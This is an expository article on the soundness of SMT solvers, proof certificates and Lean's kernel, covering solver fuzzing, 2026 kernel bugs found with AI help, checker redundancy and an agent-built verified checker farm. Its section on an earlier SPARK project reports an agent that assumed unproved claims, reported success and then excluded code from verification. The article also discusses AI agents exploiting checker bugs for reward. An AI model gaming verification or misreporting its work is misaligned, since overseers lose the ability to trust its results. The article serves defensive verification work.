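When Marabou's certificates failed at 77 leaves, Isac and colleagues gave those leaves to the SMT solver cvc5 and accepted its answers. Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, rely on SMT solvers much more heavily. They translate each claim about a program into a formula that describes a violation, and accept the claim if the solver, usually Z3, answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no violation exists.

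*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that goes through a list and keeps the largest number so far in a variable called ub. The programmer adds a loop invariant, a statement that should stay true at every step. In this case, the invariant is that before each step, ub is at least as large as every earlier number in the list. Verus asks the solver for a case in which the invariant holds before a step and fails after it. The query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus includes a large set of axioms about lists and other standard objects. The solvers are larger still, with about 519,000 lines of code in Z3 and about 358,000 in cvc5.

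As with network verifiers, the dangerous error is a wrong "unsatisfiable", because the program verifier then approves code that may be faulty. Researchers also count a wrong "satisfiable" as a soundness bug, so many of the bugs in their totals are less dangerous.

### Making test questions with known answers

Testing a solver requires formulas with known answers. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, make them by merging two formulas whose answers they already know. Take "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1", which are both satisfiable. Let z = x + y, so that x = z − y and y = z − x, and use these equations to replace some of the variables:

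x > 0, z − y > 1, z − x < 0, y < 1

Any solution to the original formulas also satisfies the merged formula if z = x + y, for example x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is therefore wrong. The merged formula is a better test than the two originals side by side because its parts depend on each other.

Combining two unsatisfiable formulas takes more care because replacing a variable can make them satisfiable. For example, replacing the second x in "x > 0 and x < 0" gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which has the solution x = 1, y = 1, z = 0. The method therefore adds the condition z = x + y. It also joins the two formulas with "or", so the solver has to show that both are unsatisfiable.

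In four months, Winterer and colleagues reported 57 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The developers confirmed 45, of which 29 were soundness bugs, 24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4. One of these, introduced by a recent change to CVC4, made the solver wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports that a simpler method, which replaces operators in existing formulas with others of a matching type, found 819 confirmed bugs in a year of testing, including 184 soundness bugs. The project's website, testsmt, now lists 386 soundness bugs in Z3 and 77 in CVC4 and cvc5. The developers have fixed 256 of the Z3 bugs and 68 of the others.

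More recent campaigns use language models to prepare the tests. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a model read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate pieces of formulas. About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports for Z3 and cvc5. Of these, 35 concerned crashes and only 4 concerned soundness bugs (3 in Z3 and 1 in cvc5). Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

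Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, tested many kinds of software for six months, and developers confirmed 18 of the bugs they found in Z3 and 19 in cvc5. In one case, Z3 returned values for whole numbers a and b that supposedly satisfied 12 = b × (a / 0.57936), but no such numbers exist because their product would have to be 6.95232. In November 2026, Philipp reported soundness defects in Z3, the solver clasp and even widely used proof checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

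Soundness bugs made up almost two thirds of the confirmed bugs in the first campaign and about a tenth of the reports in 2025. The older parts of the solvers have probably improved, though the campaigns used different methods and tested different features. These counts don't measure the chance that a particular verdict is wrong. Program verifiers use only a narrow set of solver features, and many of the bugs lie outside it. Users of newer, specialised features have less protection, as a bug in cvc5 shows.

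### A misplaced check in cvc5

The bug affected verifiers for zero-knowledge programs. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. The program becomes a list of equations over a finite field, in this case the whole numbers modulo a 77-digit prime. Anyone who finds a solution to the equations, even one the programmer didn't intend, can produce a valid proof, so a missing equation can let an attacker prove something false.

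One of cvc5's two finite-field solvers, the "split" solver, used a shortcut for sums of bits without first checking that the values were bits. To restrict a value w to a bit, a program must include the equation w(w − 1) = 0, which allows only 0 and 1. Programs often build larger numbers out of bits, as in w₁ + 2w₀. If both values are bits, this sum can't exceed 3, so if another equation sets it to 4, the solver can answer "unsatisfiable" at once. In general, a number built this way from n bits is always less than 2ⁿ.

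TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how its team found the error while testing NAVe, their verifier for programs in the zero-knowledge language Noir. They reduced the failing query to a single equation with no other conditions:

2w₀ + w₁ = 4

It has several solutions, including w₀ = 0 with w₁ = 4, but cvc5 returned "unsatisfiable". The code that checks whether the values are bits came just after the shortcut. On 27 February 2026, cvc5's developers merged a fix that moved six lines so that the check comes first.

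In an invented example, a program is supposed to accept only numbers below 4. It builds the number from two bits as v = w₁ + 2w₀, but the programmer forgets the equations that make w₀ and w₁ bits. Without them, v can be 4, with w₁ = 4 and w₀ = 0, so an attacker could prove that a forbidden number is allowed. The faulty solver would have reported that v can't be 4, which would have been correct if the bit equations had been included, and the verifier would have reported the program safe. The bug would have hidden a missing constraint, which is the kind of mistake such a verifier is supposed to find.

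Constraints do go missing in practice. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools for writing zero-knowledge programs. Seven of the bugs, including an unconstrained flag in Noir, could make the tools accept values they should reject. TBTL does not name any program that a verifier wrongly approved because of the cvc5 bug, but notes that the open-source version of Picus, another verifier, uses the same solver.

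A checked proof would have exposed the error, because any proof of cvc5's answer would have had to use the two bit equations, which the query didn't contain.

### A refutation in two lines

Proof formats are most mature for SAT solvers. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true part. In the following four, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
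4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four clauses. The LRAT proof takes two steps. Each step adds a clause and lists, as a hint, the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order the checker needs them.

| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

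An empty clause has no part that could be true, so reaching it proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. With x written as 1 and y as 2, the file contains only the lines "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0", in which each zero ends a list. Without clause 4, x and y could both be true, and the checker would reject step 6 because clauses 5 and 3 alone don't contradict each other.

The older DRAT format contains the same new clauses but no hints. For step 5, a DRAT checker assumes that x is false and then has to search the formula for clauses with only one possibility left. That is easy with four clauses, but some of the LRAT proofs in Philipp's tests are as large as 4.6 gigabytes. Searching that many clauses quickly requires complicated code, all of which becomes part of the trusted base.

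DRAT is easier for solvers to write than LRAT. A separate program, such as drat-trim, can then do the search once and add the hints. Nobody has to trust this program, because a correct LRAT checker rejects a bad hint. LRAT checkers are simple enough that researchers have proved several of them correct.

### What an SMT proof has to add

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver and several specialised parts for numbers, lists and other objects. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate how they work together with this formula:

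x < 0, y < 0, and (x + y > 0 or x × y < 0)

The SAT solver treats the four comparisons as Boolean variables a, b, c and d, so it works only with the clauses a, b and c ∨ d, which it can easily satisfy. The arithmetic part then adds the facts that two negative numbers can't have a positive sum (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) or a negative product (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d). With these two clauses, the SAT solver can prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

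An LRAT checker could confirm that final proof but not the two facts, because it has no information about what the letters stand for. According to *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024), producing an SMT proof therefore reduces to proving such facts, known as theory lemmas. The first lemma follows from adding inequalities, as in Marabou's certificates. The second needs a separate rule about the signs of products.

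DRAT and LRAT also allow steps that are unsafe in SMT proofs. They can add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as this can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a stands for x > 0, b stands for x < 0, and a formula contains only a. Since b doesn't occur in the formula, such a step can add b as a clause. The lemma ¬a ∨ ¬b then produces a contradiction, although x > 0 has solutions. Philipp's certificate format for SMT excludes these steps.

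Statements about "every" object add another difficulty. In the Verus example, the solver assumes that the invariant fails after step i and names the offending position j₀. If j₀ is less than i, the invariant from before the step applies to it. Otherwise j₀ must equal i, and the function has just compared that number with ub. It is hard for the solver to choose j₀ from the infinitely many positions to which it could apply the invariant, but the checker only has to substitute j₀ into the statement. The checker must also confirm that the name j₀ is new, since reusing an existing name would add an unjustified assumption about that object.

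Most solvers first simplify the formula, as Marabou does with its queries, and a complete certificate has to justify every simplification too.

### What Carcara and lean-smt check

Alethe is a proof format that covers theory reasoning as well as SAT steps, and cvc5 is one of the solvers that can write it. Carcara checks Alethe proofs and can expand coarse steps into more detailed ones. However, Philipp describes the existing checkers of this kind as unverified and notes that they skip some steps, so anyone who relies on Carcara has to trust its code and any steps it skips. Shah and colleagues point out that Alethe also supports fewer theories than CPC, cvc5's own format.

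*Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, lean-smt, that removes the need to trust a separate checker. It translates claims from the theorem prover Lean into a form cvc5 can process, then turns cvc5's CPC proofs into Lean proofs. Lean's kernel checks each proof in full, so a bug in cvc5 or the conversion can't get a false claim accepted unless the kernel is also faulty.

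SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one member, but a type in Lean can be empty. From "every unicorn is white", an SMT solver may conclude that a white unicorn exists, which is false if there are no unicorns. When a proof step depends on this assumption, lean-smt can convert the proof to Lean only if Lean establishes that the type has a member.

The CPC format has at least 662 rules, and lean-smt supports about 200 of them. It leaves any step it can't convert for the user to prove. Some CPC proofs also contain holes, which are steps that cvc5 didn't justify. Mohamed and colleagues compared lean-smt with two other checkers, Ethos and SMTCoq, on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from a solver competition. Ethos is an unverified checker for CPC, and SMTCoq is a verified checker for part of Alethe that reads proofs from old versions of the solver veriT.

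| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Proofs checked | Checked, with no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and lean-smt | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

For lean-smt, the last column amounts to 65% of the proofs that cvc5 produced, or 57% of all the problems. Lean-smt did much better on 5,000 problems generated from Isabelle, where it fully checked 2,847 of the 2,868 proofs that cvc5 produced. The claims that people send from a theorem prover may therefore be easier to certify than competition problems.

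Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built for program verifiers, uses a simpler format called eDRAT. An eDRAT proof lists the theory lemmas alongside the SAT steps but doesn't justify the lemmas in detail. A SAT proof checker checks the SAT steps, and other SMT solvers can confirm the lemmas one by one. Short lemmas are much easier for a solver to get right than a 6,000-line query, but an SMT solver remains in the trusted base. eDRAT also can't record simplifications, so Sundance simplifies very little.

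### The price of a proof

Shah and colleagues measured what percentage of queries from real verification projects each solver could answer within 60 seconds, and the table gives their results. F* is another program verifier, and the Verus queries are those the team didn't use while developing Sundance.

| Source of queries | Z3, no proofs | Z3, with proofs | cvc5, with proofs | Sundance, with proofs |
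|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus (4,086) | 99.8 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Dafny (11,674) | 98.0 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| F* (3,195) | 97.8 | 97.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

The comparison favours Z3, because every query comes from a project whose developers had already verified it with Z3. The queries also exclude features that Sundance doesn't support, such as multiplication of two variables. The difference between Z3's two columns, with and without proof production, is more informative. When producing proofs, Z3 solved almost as many F* queries but nearly a third fewer Dafny queries.

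A solver may produce a proof that nobody can check. Z3 writes proofs in its own format, which skips details and doesn't cover all of Z3's features. Shah and colleagues checked all of Sundance's proofs, and every check succeeded except one that ran out of time. The certified share for Dafny was therefore about 74%. Philipp used a modified Z3 to certify all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, but the project had designed its certificates around that code, so the result is weak evidence about other programs.

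Program verifiers still don't check solver proofs, according to Shah and colleagues. Producing proofs slows the solver down and can require it to switch off some of its optimisations. A Dafny user who lost a third of the queries would have to rework a third of a finished verification. Moving to another solver is also risky, because developers have tuned their verifiers to Z3 for years. Even renaming a variable can turn "unsatisfiable" into "unknown". Cebeci and colleagues investigated 11 unstable queries like this and traced 6 of them to bugs in Z3 that slowed it down or stopped it from finding a proof.

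Adding proof generation to a solver also takes a lot of work. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a competitive solver for a single theory. Proof generation was the hardest part, and it still failed on some problems despite considerable human guidance.

Developers who want to catch their own mistakes can reasonably work without certificates. A solver bug does harm only if it coincides with a bug in their program, which is unlikely to happen by accident. It becomes more likely when an AI agent writes the code and its reward depends on the verifier accepting it, because, as Philipp points out, the agent then has an incentive to look for solver bugs.

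## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two Lean checkers accepted

Lean-smt passes cvc5's proofs to Lean's kernel, so a false claim gets through only if the kernel is faulty too. The kernel was faulty in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that "disproved" the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker.

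Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file doesn't refute the conjecture, because its proof depends on a bug in the kernel.

AI systems proved many of the new mathematical results of 2026, and Lean checked them, so more mathematics now depends on its checkers being correct. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. Nobody is likely to read them all. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes researchers who use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing a proof that people can follow. The mathematician Buckmaster held back a result because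 Lean hadn't verified it yet.

### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the statement it proves is the expression's type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Given such a function f and a proof a of A, the expression f(a) is a proof of B. The kernel checks that a has type A and rejects f(a) if it doesn't.

A long proof is a very large expression of this kind, and the kernel has to examine every part of it.

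The statement False has no proof. Everything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it will accept a proof of any statement. People who look for bugs in a kernel therefore try to make it accept a proof of False.

Besides matching types, Lean's kernel evaluates recursive functions and processes new types that users define. For example, a user might define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. Because this definition mentions trees inside another type, the list, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, a special version of the list that holds only trees. Code of this sort makes the kernel larger. For comparison, the kernel of HOL Light, an older theorem prover, has about 500 lines, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out.

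Lean could be unsound because its logic contains a contradiction or because the kernel accepts something the logic doesn't allow. In an October 2023 discussion, Mario Carneiro, who has studied both possibilities, wrote that he worried more about the kernel, since a big program leaves plenty of room for trivial errors (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023).

### What nanoda, lean4lean and comparator add

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, a second kernel for Lean, in Rust. It reads proofs that Lean has exported to a file, so it doesn't have to run the code that produced them. The export of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has 112.1 million lines, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. Nanoda checks it in about half the computing time the official kernel needs. Bailey's explanation, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), is that a single-purpose program can use simpler data structures.

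Carneiro wrote another checker, lean4lean, in Lean so that he could prove things about the kernel. This is hard to do for the official kernel because it is a C++ program. Carneiro (2024) reported in *Lean4Lean* that lean4lean could check all of Mathlib, ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, and came with a proof of correctness for parts of its code.

A second kernel doesn't help if the file proves the wrong statement. Someone could redefine "prime" to mean "even" and then prove an impressive theorem about primes. The tool comparator guards against this. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, the "challenge", and an untrusted party supplies a "solution". As Lean's *Comparator* page explains, the tool then works in this order:

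1. It builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep hostile code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results.
2. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel again and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda.

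With nanoda switched on, a false proof has to get past both kernels. The sandbox and comparator's own code remain in the trusted base.

Comparator can't check whether an answer meets the intent of the question. Some challenges leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. For example, a solver may have to enter "true" or "false" for the Riemann hypothesis and prove the choice correct. A solver could instead enter "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when it holds. That proof is valid but doesn't settle the hypothesis, so the documentation recommends an additional check of every filled-in definition, possibly by a person.

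### What people believed in March 2026

Lean's official kernel had a very good record in the spring of 2026. In March, Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief developer, argued for checking proofs with several independent kernels, so that a bug in one of them wouldn't be enough to get a false proof accepted.

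In hindsight, the model's failure to find a bug in the official kernel was weak evidence that the kernel was sound, since the model may not have been good enough yet. In a December 2025 message in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute had already listed the possibility that an AI would exploit a true soundness bug in Lean. He noted that misleading AI proofs of any kind had been rare so far.

### The file of 25 July

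The summer's first kernel bug came to light a few days before Kumar's file did. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. To exploit the bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, therefore concluded that the bug opened no new line of attack and that comparator's users were safe.

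Kumar published his repository on 25 July, and the proof in it had no gaps marked as unfinished. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the team proposed a fix within an hour.

Accounts differ on when users could get the fix. On 2 August, the security researcher Brossard wrote in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) that no stable release contained it. Lean's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), list the fix in that version, dated 28 July. According to the notes, an attacker could exploit the bug even against someone who used comparator.

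The bug was in the kernel's code for nested types. Some types have a parameter that their contents never mention. For example, each member of a type Tagged(t) might hold one number, with t only a label. When a new type refers to itself inside a type like Tagged, the kernel builds an auxiliary type from Tagged's contents, which leaves out t. The kernel never checked the expression supplied for t, and an expression of the wrong type there could lead it to accept a proof of False.

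Ordinary Lean source code can't trigger the bug because the part of Lean that reads it checks these expressions first. An attacker needs a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can send a definition straight to the kernel. The postmortem classifies the fault as an implementation bug, the kind of error Carneiro had worried about, rather than a flaw in Lean's theory.

Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but older versions of nanoda had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, they didn't verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a fix was ready a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda because the file contained an expression that this version wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected.

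Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these. Either explanation would make it less surprising that both checkers failed in the same week.

In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

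Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, used the case to question the size of Lean's kernel in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle had had soundness bugs too. Isabelle's code for defining recursive functions is outside its kernel and builds them from simpler notions, so a mistake in that code can't by itself produce a false theorem. Paulson observed that the systems with large kernels are the ones that keep their proofs as objects.

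A smaller kernel would have fewer places for a bug like July's. But nanoda reads stored proofs, and HOL Light normally keeps only the theorem, so a second checker would have nothing to check.

### How much a second checker helps

If p is each checker's own chance of error, the calculation for independent failures puts the chance that two checkers both accept a false proof at p². To allow for common-mode failure, let c be the probability of a cause that makes both wrong at once, and let the checkers fail independently in all other cases. Then

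P(both wrong) = c + (1 − c)p²

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.002, the probability of a double failure is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or about 0.0021. Without the common cause it would be 0.0001, so a cause that operates once in 500 cases makes a double failure about 21 times as likely. These values are invented, but they show where improvement would help.

| Situation | Chance that every checker is wrong |
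|---|---|
| Two checkers, no common cause | 0.0001 |
| Two checkers, c = 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| Same, but each checker's own error rate is ten times lower | 0.0020 |
| Same as the second row, plus a third checker with the same common cause | 0.0020 |
| Same as the second row, but c is halved | 0.0011 |

Once c is much larger than p², better or additional checkers help little unless they also avoid the common cause. The bug in the library that two network verifiers shared was one such cause.

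The July bugs in the official kernel and nanoda were different faults in different code, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. The postmortem therefore concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

The formula describes accidental errors, so p² is not the chance that an attacker beats both checkers. An attacker can look for a bug in each checker and combine them. If an AI model had a 30% chance of finding a usable bug in each kernel, and could always combine the two, it would succeed 9% of the time.

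Most pairs of bugs probably don't combine so easily, because each checker would tend to reject the part of the file meant to fool the other. The July bug was unusually easy to combine with another because Lean's kernel ignored one expression entirely, so an attacker could use that expression to attack nanoda. The release notes for 4.32.2 warn of this combination and recommend updating nanoda as well.

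### Faults that the checkers did and didn't share

Lean4lean had the July bug too. Carneiro had ported its handling of user-defined types from the official kernel, and the port lacked the same check. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page describes it as "not really an independent implementation" and says it is expected to share some bugs with the original. Rewriting a program in another language removes some errors, such as memory faults in C++, but preserves mistakes in the algorithm. The partial proof of correctness evidently didn't cover this code.

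In August the developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to derive False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models and reported them. The release notes, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), record which other checkers each bug affected.

| Fault in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Not affected | Affected |
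| Remembered equalities | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
| Wrong test for propositions | Also fooled | Believed not affected |
| Overflowing counter | Not affected | Not reported |

The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal, and its test sometimes fails to recognise a true equality. The fault with remembered equalities arose because the kernel saved time by storing its results and chaining them together. After finding that A equals B and B equals C, it would accept that A equals C, even if the test alone would have rejected this. Its results therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons, and a carefully built file could use this inconsistency to derive False.

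The wrong test for propositions matters more to the case for redundancy than the other faults, because nanoda accepted the same false proof. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so it must stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs might contain the numbers 0 and 1, and then 0 would equal 1. Before allowing an extraction, the kernel tests whether the expression is a proof. When the test couldn't determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and the extraction went ahead.

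So c isn't zero for Lean's kernel and nanoda, even though different people wrote them in different languages. Lean4lean, the port, probably would have caught this fault. The amount of code two checkers share is a useful but rough guide to their independence. Four faults are far too few to estimate c, particularly since people found them by attacking the official kernel first.

The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The official kernel uses this code, and an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could corrupt the kernel's data through it. Lean4lean presumably uses the runtime too, since it is a Lean program, but Nanoda doesn't. The developers also began to require a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions contain bugs that can make Lean accept false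 results in rare cases.

Some of the summer's other fixes mattered less to outside users. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind Kumar's file. According to the notes, only two of the five could get a false proof past comparator, and an external checker such as nanoda protects against those as well.

### Compiled code and the runtime

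The editor can also show a tick for a false proof even when the kernel has no bug. Lean lets a proof run a calculation as compiled machine code, which is much faster than evaluating it inside the kernel. The kernel accepts the result as an axiom without repeating the calculation, so the compiler and the runtime become part of the trusted base.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. A user could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece is empty and by compiled code that it isn't. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the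 editor displayed the blue ticks that mark a finished proof.

The trick is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and this theorem used a fourth besides Lean's three standard ones. Comparator would reject the proof if the user permitted only those three. The July proof was harder to spot. Brossard built a proof of 0 = 1 from the same bug, and Lean listed no axioms for it.

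All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the string mismatch. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report, and one for the mismatch within five days.

People can easily rely on compiled code without intending to. A user who replied to regehr (2026) on Mastodon had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to prove a standard theorem. The proof used compiled code to check a list of cases, and the user was unwilling to trust the runtime for this.

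Lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, had a different kind of problem. Its developers had proved the program correct for every possible input, but in April 2026 a tester found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no specification ruled out. The other, in the C++ runtime, was a heap overflow, a fault in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it.

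Commenters on Hacker News objected to headlines about a bug in verified software, since the tester had found no error in the proved code itself. They were right that the kernel wasn't at fault, but a server running the software could still crash. A second kernel wouldn't have helped, because the proof was valid. A person had to notice the missing specification, and finding the overflow required testing the finished program.

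### The Lean Kernel Arena and the new guidance

After the July bug, the organisation that develops Lean promised more tests and more independent checkers. Much of this work takes place in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on the same set of exported proofs. In February 2026 it had five separate checkers. By late November it had 36 entries, written in languages including Haskell, C#, COBOL and x86 assembly.

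The site gives each checker 97 invalid proofs to reject, 150 valid ones to accept, and 30 tests with no required answer. A checker may decline a test it can't handle. The site ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, since those are the dangerous mistakes. These are some of the November results.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Computing time for Mathlib |
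|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 16 minutes |
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 34 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40 minutes |
| tenet | C# | 0 | 0 | 47 minutes |

Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accepted none, though some declined many tests. Anyone can download nearly all of the tests and fix a checker until it passes them, so a perfect score is better evidence that a checker is free of known bugs than that it is free of unknown ones.

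There are also fewer independent checkers than entries, because several entries are versions of the same program, including two of the official kernel. The page *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that some of the others are. Breitner's checker takes a different approach to user-defined types and caught both exploits that used remembered equalities.

Using more checkers leads to more disagreements. Lean4lean rejects a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that the official kernel and nanoda accept. The Arena counts this as lean4lean's mistake. An auditor who requires every checker to agree would have to investigate such cases.

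The official kernel has also gained extra checks. When a user defines a type, the kernel generates the rules for induction on it. It used to trust these rules, but since August it has checked them like any other definition. This should stop some exploits even if the bugs behind them haven't been found.

Lean's manual describes increasingly strict checks for users in *Validating a Lean Proof*. Blue ticks show that the kernel accepted a theorem, but they can appear even when an earlier result it depends on has a gap. The list of axioms reveals such gaps, and would have exposed the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The tool lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that a program added without checking them. The last check, comparator, would have stopped Hulin's exploit. Catching Kumar's file required comparator with an up-to-date nanoda, and catching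 the false proof that nanoda accepted in August required yet another kernel.

The manual recommends comparator only for high-risk uses, such as proof competitions with large prizes. But it also classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, whatever the requester's intentions. That seems right, since rewarding a model for accepted proofs encourages it to exploit kernel bugs as much as solver bugs. Comparator is therefore the sensible default for a large share of the proofs people now produce. The public leaderboard *lean eval* already runs both comparator and nanoda on every submitted AI proof.

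Updating a checker also carries a risk, because someone may have tampered with the downloaded copy. A Hacker News commenter expects AI models to tamper with distributed copies of a checker more often than they exploit soundness bugs. The Arena's tests would not detect changes to a user's own copy of nanoda.

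## A tool chain in which AI agents built verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. In November 2026 Philipp, of the German security company secunet, applied the same caution to a whole chain of tools. AI agents wrote programs that check the answers of several kinds of solver, and wrote proofs that these programs are correct. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. Philipp calls the result a verification farm. It follows zero trust, a principle from network security that no component should be trusted merely because of its position in the system. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it.

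An earlier project shows why the agents get no more trust than the solvers. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write cryptographic software and verify it in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with its own program verifier. One agent couldn't prove some required claims, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places instead.

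### One specification and two checkers

For each certificate format, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle. For LRAT, the SAT proof format with hints, it takes only 26 lines, and the main theorem is short too:

if the checker accepts proof P for formula F, then F has no solution

The agents wrote a checker in Isabelle, proved this theorem about it, and used Isabelle's code generator to turn it into a program, the reference checker. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus.

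Verus can't read Isabelle definitions, so the agents copied them into Verus line by line. Review and testing support the claim that the copy matches the original, but no tool has proved it. The two checkers have separate data structures and proofs, but they aren't fully independent because the agents that wrote the Rust versions had read the Isabelle ones.

On large proofs, the Rust checker for LRAT was as fast as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, when both used one thread. With eight threads, it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. The proved checker for Marabou's certificates, by contrast, was far slower than its unverified counterpart.

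The project freezes each specification after review. The agent implementing it can report a problem, but the environment blocks the agent from editing the specification. Otherwise, an agent could make a hard proof easy by weakening the statement to be proved. Any mistake that review misses stays in the frozen specification until somebody notices it.

Every program in the farm also comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything its verification assumes without checking. It includes each assumption in the proofs, each unverified parser, each piece of code that prints a verdict and each external tool, with a reason for accepting each one. A separate program searches the code for commands that bypass verification and raises an error if they differ from the manifest. No outside party yet signs the manifests or ties them to a particular compiled program, so a customer can't be sure that a manifest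 belongs to the program it came with.

The human reviewed about 5,100 lines, half of them Isabelle specifications and half Verus copies of those specifications. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. This greatly reduces the amount of human review, but the trusted base also includes roughly another 9,800 lines of parsers, drivers, output code and process tools that no human read.

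### What a certificate from Z3 contains

The agents modified Z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable". A small query shows the format. It has three conditions, in which p is any property:

a = b, p(a), not p(b)

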